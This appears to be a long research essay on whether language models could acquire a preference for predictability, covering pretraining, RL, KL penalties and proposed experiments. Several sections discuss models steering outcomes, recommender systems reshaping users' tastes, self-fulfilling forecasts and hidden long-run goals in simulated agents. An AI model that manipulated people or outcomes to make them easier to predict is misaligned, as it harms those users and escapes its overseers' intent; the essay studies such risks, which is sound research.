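The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of the pairs. A model judge that made the same choices might just be recognising better writing. The researchers didn't run the judges on these pairs, because too many of the surprising stories were poor.

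Even if a model clearly favoured predictable writing when judging text, that wouldn't count as a preference about behaviour. The model gives up nothing by rating such writing highly, and the rating doesn't change what happens to the model next.

### What a desire requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theories define desire by dispositions to act. In the simplest version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This is too broad, since a person who stutters is disposed to stutter but doesn't desire to. Many philosophers therefore prefer a stricter version, in which a person who desires something is disposed to take whatever actions they believe are likely to bring it about. For example, someone who wants a mango will look in the fridge, then go to the shop, then ask a friend.

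A repetition loop resembles a stutter. To meet the stricter definition, a model would need to estimate internally how predictable the result of each action would be, and its choice of action would have to depend on that estimate.

The philosopher Dennis Stampe pointed out that a nervous tennis player who believes a certain serve will lead to a double fault may serve that way without wanting to fault. Language models are especially prone to similar behaviour because they produce text by predicting it. A warning in the prompt that the next paragraph will be repetitive makes repetition more likely. A good test therefore makes predictability depend on an action to which the model wouldn't already assign a high probability.

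The encyclopedia also distinguishes intrinsic desires, which are for things wanted at least partly for themselves, from instrumental desires, which are for things wanted as a means to something else. On its account, the stronger of two desires is the one a person acts on when they can satisfy only one.

### A choice between 60% and 70%

Suppose a model can use either of two tools to complete a job. The steady tool always returns the same message and succeeds 60% of the time. The varied tool returns one of ten equally likely messages and succeeds 70% of the time. The messages contain nothing useful. Over 100 jobs, a model that always uses the steady tool will average ten fewer successes than one that always uses the varied tool.

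The messages are essential to the test because, if only success and failure counted, the varied tool would be more predictable than the steady one, with an entropy of 0.61 nats against 0.67. The varied tool's ten messages add ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which brings its total to 2.91. The steady tool's message adds nothing, so its total stays at 0.67.

Suppose the model values each tool at

value = probability of success − λ × entropy,

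where λ is the probability of success it would give up to avoid one nat of entropy. It chooses the steady tool if 0.6 − 0.67λ is greater than 0.7 − 2.91λ, which requires λ to be above about 0.045. Researchers could estimate λ by making the steady tool less and less successful. If the model switched when that tool's success rate fell to 50%, λ would be about 0.09.

Choosing the steady tool could still have other explanations. The model may not know the odds: if it tries each tool ten times, the steady one will do at least as well as the varied one about 40% of the time by chance. With 100 tries each, this falls to about 8%. The model may also favour a tool because of its name or its place in the list, so researchers should swap the names and positions between trials. They should record probabilities as well as choices, because under greedy decoding a model that gives one tool a 51% probability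 would choose it every time. An aversion to failure can't explain the result, since the varied tool fails less often.

### Four tests

Giving something up for predictability is one of four tests that together would make a strong case for a preference. The examples assume that a setting controls whether the varied tool shuffles its messages.

| Test | Example of a positive result | What it rules out |
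|---|---|---|
| Paying a cost | The model uses the steady tool and completes fewer jobs | That the predictable option was simply the best one, or broke a tie |
| Changing the surroundings | It spends a turn switching off the shuffling | That it only favours likely tokens, without regard to what follows |
| Finding new means | When the setting is locked, it writes a filter that replaces every message with the same word | A fixed habit, like a stutter |
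| Unfamiliar tasks | It does the same in a game with new rules and symbols | A habit learned for one kind of task |

Each test is weak alone. Language models copy even random strings they have never seen, so a simple tendency to repeat can carry over to unfamiliar tasks. A model might also switch off the shuffling because programmers often do this when debugging. Combining the tests in an unfamiliar setting would make imitation a less likely explanation. Researchers should also include a control in which the messages start out fixed and the model can make them vary, to detect models that change every setting they find.

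A model that passed all four might still want predictability only as a means, perhaps because predictable tools are usually easier to work with. To test this, researchers could offer the choice on a final job, after which the model has no use for either tool. If it still gave up some chance of success for a steady message, that would be better evidence that it valued predictability for its own sake. A habit left over from earlier jobs could produce the same choice, so the final job would need a new way to make things predictable.

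### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic might accept all of these results and still deny that the model desires anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rival theories on which desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, or on which you desire something only if it appears good to you. Galen Strawson, who defends a pleasure-based theory, argues that desire requires consciousness. No choice between tools could establish that a model is conscious. On interpretationist theories, having a desire means behaving in ways that make it reasonable to attribute one to you. A sceptic can use these theories too, by treating the model's "preference" as a convenient summary of its behaviour with no single inner state behind it.

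These objections matter more for whether a model has feelings or interests than for whether it would sacrifice success for predictability, which depends only on what it is disposed to do. The more serious doubt about that second question is whether a model's choices in a test carry over to the rest of its behaviour.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that models' preferences often don't act as incentives. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94.4% of the rest. The researchers then gave the models writing and translation tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was the best. Other models judged the work without seeing the promise.

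| Comparison | How often judges chose the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models did better work when told to, but promising them an outcome they had ranked highly made no detectable difference. Perhaps they didn't believe the promises. The prospect of harmful outcomes lowered the quality of their work, so they weren't ignoring the promises altogether, although training to avoid harmful requests could explain that result. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models available, and none of their outcomes involved predictability.

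The same gap could appear with the two tools. A model might choose the steady one whenever a researcher offers the choice, yet do nothing to make its surroundings predictable during ordinary work. Researchers could check this by offering steady messages on later jobs as a reward for good work and measuring whether the work improves.

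## Could training on prediction create the preference?

One argument that pretraining would teach a model to prefer predictable text runs as follows:

1. Training favours whatever gives a low log loss.
2. Text that is easy to predict gives a low log loss.
3. A capable model would therefore steer towards text that is easy to predict.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion also requires the model's predictions to affect the text it has to predict. Under teacher forcing they don't. When the model trains on a court judgment, for example, the next word is the same whatever the model predicted. An easy document gives a lower loss than a hard one, but the model can't replace a hard document with an easy one by predicting differently.

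This is easy to miss because the same model later generates text by reading its own output. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that a common criticism of language models does not distinguish this way of generating text from teacher forcing.

### A two-token example

Suppose every training document has two tokens. The first is A or B, equally often. The token after A is always the same. The token after B is one of eight equally likely ones, which amounts to three bits of uncertainty. (A bit is the surprise of a fair coin flip, about 0.69 nats.)

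A model that gives the true probabilities has a loss of 1 bit on the first token. Its loss on the second token is 0 bits after A and 3 bits after B, an average of 1.5, so its total loss averages 2.5 bits per document.

Now suppose the model gives A, the easy option, a probability of 0.9. Half the documents still begin with B, and their first-token loss rises from 1 bit to 3.32. For documents that begin with A, it falls to 0.15 bits. The average loss on the first token therefore rises to 1.74 bits. The average loss on the second token stays the same, because the documents contain as many hard endings as before, so the total rises to 3.24 bits.

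Leaning towards A does make the text more predictable when the model writes it. The model begins with A nine times in ten, so the entropy is 0.47 bits at the first token and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 bits at the second, or 0.77 bits in total.

| Probability given to A | Loss on fixed text (bits) | Entropy of the model's own text (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.55 | 2.51 | 2.34 |
| 0.90 | 3.24 | 0.77 |
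| 0.99 | 4.83 | 0.11 |

Pretraining lowers only the loss on fixed text. The gradient of that loss with respect to A's score is the model's probability for A minus the share of documents that begin with A. Here the gradient is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so updates lower A's score until the model's probability matches that share. The gradient doesn't depend on the uncertainty after B.

However, training corrects a small lean towards A only weakly. Giving A a probability of 0.55 adds only about 0.007 bits to the loss on fixed text, while it reduces the entropy of the model's own text by about 0.16 bits. If such a lean arose for some other reason, it might persist uncorrected in contexts that are rare in the training data, but training would not have rewarded it.

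### Planning, sharing effort and steering

Language models do look ahead, but that doesn't necessarily mean they also steer. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on an AI safety forum, distinguishes three senses in which a model could be short-sighted.

Pretraining rewards planning that improves the current prediction. A model predicts the next move in a chess game better if it works out how the opponent will respond, and choosing between "a" and "an" requires some idea of the word that follows.

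Training can also trade accuracy at one position for accuracy at another. Attention lets later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones, so training also adjusts the earlier computation to help with later predictions. A model with limited capacity may therefore predict one token slightly less accurately in order to predict a later one better. According to the post, a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" immediately starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

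The post describes experiments meant to remove this effect by preventing training from adjusting earlier computation to help later positions. They compared four ordinary transformers with four modified ones, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The modification did little harm to the smallest model but more to larger ones. The experiments were informal and the post gives no figures, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect.

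Steering means choosing a token because of the text that will follow it. A model that never steers is consequence-blind, a term *Underspecification of Oracle AI* introduced for question-answering systems that ignore the effects of their answers. The post argues that training on human text is consequence-blind even though it rewards planning and sharing effort.

A reader's comment on the post illustrates the difference with Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. Imagine that one part of a model predicts the tenth number, 55, and a weaker part then has to predict the eleventh, 89. The weaker part could do this by addition if it also had the ninth number, 34. The first part could supply it by writing 55.0000000000034. During training, though, the weaker part receives the true document, which contains only 55, so the first part would lose accuracy without helping the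 weaker part.

The two parts can still share an internal calculation of 34. Training rewards one part for helping the other through the network's internal activity, but not through the text.

A consequence-blind model can still write about people who plan or like routine. If a story's narrator eats the same breakfast every day, a good predictor will have the narrator eat it again. The preference belongs to the character, and it should disappear when the narrator changes.

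### Predictions that change the outcome

Training on fixed text doesn't reward steering, but it may not teach a model to avoid it either. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make this point about models that predict the world. They first assume that a predictor makes each output as accurate as it can, and doesn't choose early outputs to make later predictions easier. They then ask whether training would produce such a predictor.

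A model's predictions never influenced the historical text it learned from, and that text contains no case in which a prediction should have changed the outcome but didn't. Training therefore neither rewarded nor penalised the model for considering how its predictions might affect outcomes, so its behaviour once its outputs have effects depends on how it generalises.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts share prices. If it predicts a fall and investors believe it, they sell and the price falls. Suppose a published forecast of a 60% chance of a fall leaves the chance at 60%, but a forecast of 99% causes enough selling to raise it to 99%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average loss of 0.97 bits and the second 0.08. A forecaster that took its own influence into account would therefore publish the second, even if it were minimising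 its loss on that forecast alone.

They warn that such a model would have an incentive to manipulate the world "towards predictability", and observe that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. But only a model that already chooses forecasts by their effects would have this incentive, and training on historical data doesn't determine whether a model will choose them that way.

The same problem could arise when a language model recognises that it is reading its own output. In the two-token example, if the model writes the text itself, any probability it gives A is accurate, whether 0.5, 0.9 or 1, because A will then appear that often. If the model also tried to minimise its loss on its own text, it would choose A every time and bring the loss to zero.

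The rise in entropy that Cao and colleagues measured under pure sampling suggests that base models don't do this much, though perhaps those models didn't recognise the text as their own. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports that larger models often become aware that they are generating text, partly because the text drifts away from anything in the training data. Some readers doubted this and asked for a reproducible demonstration.

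Hubinger and colleagues consider several safeguards, such as asking only about the past or about a world in which nobody sees the prediction. They are unsure whether ordinary training would favour consequence-blindness, because a prediction can affect its own outcome in many ways. It may influence the people who read it, other AI systems that predict it, or the questions people ask next.

### Recommender systems

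Recommender systems may be a counterexample to the teacher-forcing argument. Predicting which article a person will click is much like a language model's task, yet a recommender system could improve its score by changing people's tastes until their clicks are easier to predict, or by driving away the people whose clicks are hardest to predict.

A recommender that keeps learning from its users differs because its earlier choices helped to cause the clicks it has to predict. The missing premise is therefore true in this case. The system could gain by influencing users, but it may not learn to do so.

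In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a learner takes such an opportunity. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learning algorithm wouldn't teach that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience. They built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, to find out which algorithms keep the incentive hidden.

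In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The loss is the squared error, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average loss of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second reduces the loss to about 1.25, because it adds 0.25 to the first number's error but removes the second's.

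This is close to a direct test of steering towards predictability. Ordinary gradient descent passed it, almost always predicting values near zero. Gradient descent adjusts each prediction according to that prediction's own error, so it never gives the first prediction credit for making the second number easier to predict.

### Outer training loops

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed the test.

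The outer loop compares how well the learners perform, regardless of why. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 for the first number gets a second number that is easier to predict, so it is more likely to have a low loss and be copied. The loss function stays the same, and each learner still uses ordinary gradient descent between selections.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past choice:

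| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers used algorithms that gave future rewards no weight, so the intended behaviour was to defect.

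A simple policy-gradient learner defected, but adding population-based training often produced cooperation. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs even without population-based training. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly experienced cooperating after it had cooperated and defecting after it had defected. This distorted its comparison of the two actions. An algorithm can therefore favour actions with good later effects even when its designers set it to ignore future rewards.

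Krueger and colleagues also proposed moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that another learner receives the benefit of its earlier choices. In both unit tests, this reduced failures nearly to the level without an outer loop, except with small populations and very frequent selection, where cooperation still reached 20% in some cases.

They then simulated a news recommender whose choices changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and faster, and changed the mix of users faster. The user base typically ended up with just one type of user. Moving learners between environments didn't help much here. Because they built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, it provides evidence that an outer loop can increase this effect, but not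 about how strong the effect is in real recommenders.

Developers of language models also choose among trained versions. If they keep the version that best predicts conversations in which it took part, they could select one that makes those conversations more predictable. A version can't gain this advantage when developers compare log loss on a fixed set of human documents, because it can't influence the text.

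*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that would forbid this kind of selection. Training would be "consequence-invariant", meaning that every update depends only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions. Developers couldn't choose among saved versions of the predictor by their performance after deployment. They could record the effects of a prediction, but only as data for a later training run.

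### Training on text that models wrote

Much new training text comes from earlier language models, so a model can influence what its successors learn. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* acknowledges that consequence-blindness does not fully hold in this case, and that the effects are unclear.

In the two-token example, suppose a model that gives A a probability of 0.9 writes half of the next training set, and people write the other half. A then begins 70% of the documents. The lowest possible loss for the successor is 1.78 bits instead of 2.5, so the first model has made prediction easier by writing A more often. But the first model has finished training, so the lower loss doesn't change its weights. The successor learns to give A a probability of 0.7 because that matches its data, not because A leads to a token that is easier to predict.

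Even a long chain of such models needn't favour predictable text. If an accurate model writes the entire training set for its successor by pure sampling, and each successor does the same, chance will change the share of A a little each time. A token that disappears can't return, so eventually only A or B will remain. The two outcomes are equally likely if A and B start with equal shares. If only B remains, chance will eventually reduce its eight endings to one as well. The text then becomes perfectly predictable, although no model in the chain favoured predictable continuations.

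Developers can introduce a bias towards predictable text when they select the training data. The document that begins with A has a probability of 0.5, and each of the eight documents that begin with B has a probability of 0.0625. If developers keep only the texts to which the model assigns the highest probability, they will keep the one that begins with A, and the next model will learn to favour it. The bias comes from the developers' filter, but the next model could still show it in its own writing.

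Hubinger and colleagues are more concerned about fine-tuning a model on its own outputs than about adding ordinary text, because training on its own outputs could encourage self-fulfilling predictions. If developers keep only the highly rated outputs, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002, Hubinger and colleagues regard the process as essentially the same as reinforcement learning. The model still learns from fixed text at each update, but developers have already used ratings to select which of its outputs that text includes.

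### Goals that training didn't reward

A model could also acquire a preference that its training never rewarded. People's liking for ice cream is a common analogy. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought nourishing food, and their descendants now enjoy a food that didn't exist at the time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, applied this idea to text prediction on a podcast in 2023. He guessed that a system trained hard to predict humans might come to like tiny "pseudo-things" that count as human by its standards but are much easier to predict. He called this a "very unreliable wild guess", and it concerns what the system would like to exist, not how it would write. Still, a system that liked such things could have reason to steer towards simple, predictable characters.

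Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that predicting text is something GPT models do, not something they want to do. Similarly, water tends to settle where its gravitational energy is lowest, but it doesn't dig out lakebeds to get lower still. People's brains constantly learn to predict what they will see, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make their predictions more accurate.

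Pope later conceded that the comparison with people was too strong. The brain uses some of its own activity to compute rewards, and a person might learn to dislike unpredictable surroundings for their own sake if they often came before something bad. Pope still thought that people rarely give much weight to predictability. A dislike formed this way would come from learning from rewards, so the concession doesn't suggest that prediction alone would create it.

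Pope's most direct evidence is that when a prompt tells models they can influence their future training data, they choose text that suits the role in the prompt, not simply the most predictable text. Pope gives no figures, and a model may not believe such a prompt. The reply also mainly addresses a desire to predict well, whereas Yudkowsky's guess was about a liking for certain easily predicted things. A model could have that liking without wanting to predict well.

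Other writers argue that a good predictor is likely to develop goals of some kind. *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the best predictor of the data is probably a consequentialist (a system that chooses actions for their outcomes), because consequentialists are more general than collections of rules of thumb. One objection in the discussion is that developers normally fit predictors to past observations and then extrapolate, without putting an agent in charge of making its predictions come true.

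*Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs* describes how training on prediction might still produce an agent. If training resembles a search for simple programs, it might find one that simulates a character called Azazel, who could have goals of his own. The program would give him the text and the information that he is inside a language model.

These arguments don't explain why the goal would be predictability. An Azazel who wanted power could predict the training text just as well. Hubinger and colleagues describe a more relevant possibility, an agent that tries to maximise its long-run predictive accuracy. It might make a poor prediction now to make later ones easier. If it understood that training documents were fixed, it would predict them honestly and start steering only when its outputs could affect what came next. Its loss during training would be the same as an honest predictor's.

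This agent would value predictability as a means to accuracy. Because predictable text is easier to predict accurately, predictability would almost always help, and the agent might behave much like one that valued it for its own sake.

Hubinger and colleagues give some reasons to expect an honest predictor instead. Most of the complexity in predicting text comes from modelling the world, and once a model can do that, the goal of predicting the next token adds little complexity. Pretraining also doesn't directly reward long-term goals, so acquiring one would be an extra step. But a language model has to predict people who plan for the long term, and later training could repurpose the mechanisms it uses for that. They think reinforcement learning makes this more likely.

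Their argument from simplicity is stronger against unrelated goals than against long-run accuracy, which is nearly as simple to specify as next-token accuracy. A better reason to doubt that pretraining would produce this agent is that pretraining doesn't reward long-term goals.

Bengio and colleagues try to bound the risk that training produces a harmful predictor by accident. Their theorem has the form

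probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of loss, before training has favoured any of them, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that favours harm.

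The theorem doesn't establish that either number is small for a real system. The proposed predictor also differs from an ordinary language model because it learns to distinguish facts from people's claims, which is partly meant to keep it from adopting the drives of the people described in its training text. The argument about rarity is also harder to apply to a mild preference for predictable text. A single rule that slightly favours predictable continuations could affect many contexts at once, and the two-token example shows that a slight preference hardly raises the loss.

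### A unit test for language models

In 2023, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposed giving the prisoner's dilemma from Krueger and colleagues to pretrained language models. This is difficult because the original test compares learning algorithms, whereas a pretrained model has already learned, so researchers would have to tell it what to aim for.

Researchers could explain the goal in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. The post's preferred method is to fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning that rewards only the current round. If the model still cooperated with its future self, that would be fairly strong evidence of a dangerous system, according to the post. That conclusion seems too strong without a further control, because Q-learning sometimes produced cooperation in a simple learner with no pretraining. Researchers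 would need to fine-tune a randomly initialised network in the same way and check that it defects.

Imitation is a bigger problem, because human writing contains many people who cooperate or make sacrifices for later benefits, and a consequence-blind model might cooperate because it is predicting such a person. A reader of the post saw this as a central obstacle and suggested looking for behaviour that appears across a surprisingly wide range of prompts. The reply suggested testing the model far from its training data, perhaps in an invented language, and verifying that simple imitation no longer works there. A capable model might also recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data.

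The prisoner's dilemma measures willingness to give up reward now for more reward later, not a preference for predictability. Researchers could test for that preference more directly by building an invented language around the two-token example. They would train a model on documents in which A and B are equally common but only A has a predictable continuation, then measure the probability it gives each token. They would swap the roles of A and B in a second run, in case the model favoured one symbol for another reason.

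A consequence-blind model that had learned the language well should give each symbol a probability of about 0.5, whether the preceding text came from the training documents or from the model itself. If the model favoured the predictable symbol only after its own text, that would be harder to explain as imitation, although researchers would first have to check that errors in that text hadn't caused the difference.

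## Could rewarding success create the preference?

In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, each token the model samples becomes part of its later input, and the reward for the whole answer changes the probability of its early tokens. Suppose that in the two-token example the model writes the text itself and earns a reward whenever the ending passes some check. If the ending passes 90% of the time after A, the token with the predictable ending, and 60% of the time after B, training will raise the probability of A, and the model will have learned to choose a token for the sake of what follows.

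The model has learned to steer towards passing the check. If the endings pass equally often after A and B, choosing A brings no more reward on average than choosing B, even though A has one possible ending and B has eight.

### Any mixture of right answers earns the same reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward,

J = Σ p(y) r(y),

where p(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and r(y) is the reward for it. Entropy doesn't appear in the formula. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five possible answers, three of them right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

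| Model | Probabilities of the three right answers | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.50 | 1.57 |
| Always gives one right answer | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps the base model's proportions | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Gives all three equally often | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1.10 |

The last three models all earn the maximum, so the reward gives no reason to prefer the one with zero entropy.

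Ties like this are common when a program marks answers right or wrong, but rare when a reward model gives fine-grained scores. If one poem scores 0.812 and every other poem scores less, a model maximises expected reward by writing that poem every time. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) regard this as a flaw in the objective, because it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. The resulting model is completely predictable, but it writes that poem because the poem scored highest, and it would write a different poem if that one had scored 0.813.

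The training algorithm may favour one answer even when the objective doesn't. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that under the plain policy gradient, the probabilities of two answers i and j change according to

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where a is the advantage. If both answers are right, their advantages are equal and the likelier one pulls ahead. Suppose two right answers start at 50% and 30%, and the only wrong answer has the remaining 20%. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the right ones will be at about 78% and 21%. After that the drift continues ever more slowly, because the advantages shrink as mistakes become rare.

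When rewards are tied, this collapse depends on the optimisation algorithm, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling it inevitable whatever the algorithm. Under the natural policy gradient, two answers with equal advantages keep their ratio. The plain update has an extra factor of p, the answer's probability, which makes the policy collapse onto the answer that started ahead. Sinha and colleagues removed that factor by dividing each answer's reward by how often the answer appeared in its group. On a small grid with four equally good peaks, ordinary GRPO settled mostly on one peak, while the modified version covered all four. As with the covariance rule and the random-reward runs, entropy fell under ordinary GRPO without any reward for predictability.

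### What the KL penalty favours

With a KL penalty, the objective becomes

Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p‖p_ref),

where p_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible distribution is

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. They interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a check for correctness.

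Two answers with the same reward have the same exponential factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two right answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.6. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities are about 0.62, 0.21 and 0.17. Both right answers become more likely, but the first is still three times as likely as the second. The same holds for steering, so if every ending in the two-token example earns the same reward, A keeps its probability of 0.5.

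The penalty therefore favours whatever is typical of the reference model, which needn't be predictable. It can even allow a large rise in entropy. If a reference model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over ten right answers, its entropy is 0.56 nats. With a small β, the optimal policy spreads nearly all its probability evenly over the ten right answers, raising the entropy to about 2.30 nats.

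In practice this protection is weak. If a model has two equally likely right answers and drops one, the divergence rises by ln 2, so the penalty rises by about 0.69β. With β = 0.001, that is less than a thousandth of the reward for a right answer, and a small drift in the updates could easily outweigh it. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that models trained with the usual penalty can settle on a few "shortcut" solutions that the reference model already contained, and lose other ways of reasoning.

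A strong penalty preserves more variety but sometimes greatly reduces the share of problems solved. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters. On a task called PantryPlan, where the initial model had a diversity score of 0.91, the strongest penalty kept the score at 0.93, and the model solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty cut the share of problems solved to 21%, compared with 82% for a method that rehearsed earlier correct solutions. These results fit the formula, since the penalty preserves the reference model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

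### Narrow answers that are easier to get right

The formula assumes that the model can represent any distribution. Dymetman argues that real models can't, which pushes them towards narrow output. A model can easily learn to write one correct text, but to produce all correct texts in the right proportions, it must coordinate its choices across many positions.

Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last digits match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are correct. The model is given only the previous digit when it generates the next one, so it doesn't have access to the first digit when it generates the last.

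| Penalty strength β | Entropy (nats) | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

A model that produced only the correct sequences, in the base model's proportions, would have an entropy of about 2.0 nats. The trained model also stopped producing correct sequences such as 010, which it couldn't produce reliably without also producing mistakes such as 011. A narrower distribution therefore earns more reward in this case.

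However, the model could have been right every time without settling on 000, by choosing any first digit and copying it twice. This would also have kept it closer to the base model. Limited memory therefore explains the narrowing to three sequences, but not the final step from three to one. That step was probably an accident of optimisation. When Dymetman removed the memory limit, training with a weak penalty still collapsed, but the collapse was substantially reduced when training started from a solution found with a moderate penalty.

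### Two plans

The same pressure could affect how an agent chooses between plans. Suppose one plan has ten steps, each of which the model carries out correctly 99% of the time, and another has three steps, each of which it carries out correctly 90% of the time. If every step has to succeed, the ten-step plan works about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and the three-step plan about 73% (0.9³). A model that tries both equally often succeeds about 82% of the time. The longer plan does better than that average, so training makes the model more likely to choose it.

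Small differences in reliability matter more as tasks get longer. A model that is 99% reliable per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and one that is 99.9% reliable has the same chance of completing about 690. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that accuracy per step falls as a task goes on, partly because models make more mistakes when their earlier ones are in the context. Written reasoning reduced this effect. The ten-step plan would lose its lead if its average reliability fell below 96.9% per step.

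The strongest argument for an instrumental preference is that a model often carries out familiar, predictable steps more reliably, so training on success will tend to favour them. But behaviour can be reliable without being predictable, and vice versa. To show this, the table adds a version of the ten-step plan in which the model picks at random from four equally good methods at each step, and a plan that always fails in the same way.

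| Plan | Chance of success | Entropy of what happens (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 73% | 0.98 |
| Ten steps, one method each | 90% | 0.56 |
| Ten steps, four equally good methods each | 90% | 14.4 |
| One step that always fails | 0% | 0 |

A reward for success doesn't distinguish between the two ten-step plans. Researchers could test what a trained model values by having it choose between the varied ten-step plan and the three-step plan. A model that values only reliability would choose the varied plan. A model would choose the three-step plan if it were willing to give up more than about 1.3 percentage points of success to avoid one nat of entropy, on the scale used for the steady and varied tools.

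Training on success could still fail to separate a preference for predictable plans from a preference for reliable ones. If the more predictable plan were also the more reliable one in every training task, a model that chose plans by their predictability would receive as much reward as one that chose them by their chance of success, and training wouldn't correct it. A preference that began as a useful shortcut could then persist in situations where it led to worse results.

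A strong preference for predictable behaviour would often reduce reward. For example, a model that gives the same answer to every mathematics problem is very predictable but nearly always wrong. A milder preference, such as keeping to a familiar method when another would work slightly better, would reduce reward very little and could survive for longer.

### *Predicting vs. Acting*

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that successful agents need to be predictable to themselves. They found that RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo were worse than the base models at predicting text written by people. The RLHF versions had higher log loss on all four kinds of text tested, including chat data similar to what they had trained on. Further training on each collection of text didn't close the gap.

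The RLHF models were also worse at ranking possible words, which badly scaled probabilities alone wouldn't explain. Li and colleagues had Llama 2 guess the last word of narrative passages, which tests only how it ranks the possible words. The 7-billion-parameter base model was right 68% of the time and its RLHF version 57%. At 70 billion parameters the gap was only about one percentage point, but the RLHF version made an average of 8.6 wrong guesses before reaching the right word, compared with 6.2 for the base model.

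On human text, the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. On their own text, by contrast, the RLHF models gave their most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models on either human or generated text. Some of this confidence reflects low entropy. Li and colleagues tried to allow for this by adjusting the sampling so that both kinds of model used a similarly wide range of phrases, and the base model was still less confident.

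They then looked for signs that the models were planning ahead. They trained simple linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one from the internal activity of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The probes did better on the RLHF model's own text than on the base model's, but the RLHF model's text was also easier to predict in general, so this doesn't show that it planned further ahead. The base model's activity even predicted the RLHF model's text better than the RLHF model's activity predicted the base model's text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that in ordinary text, the accuracy of such probes in three models had fallen to about the level of guessing common words by eight tokens ahead.

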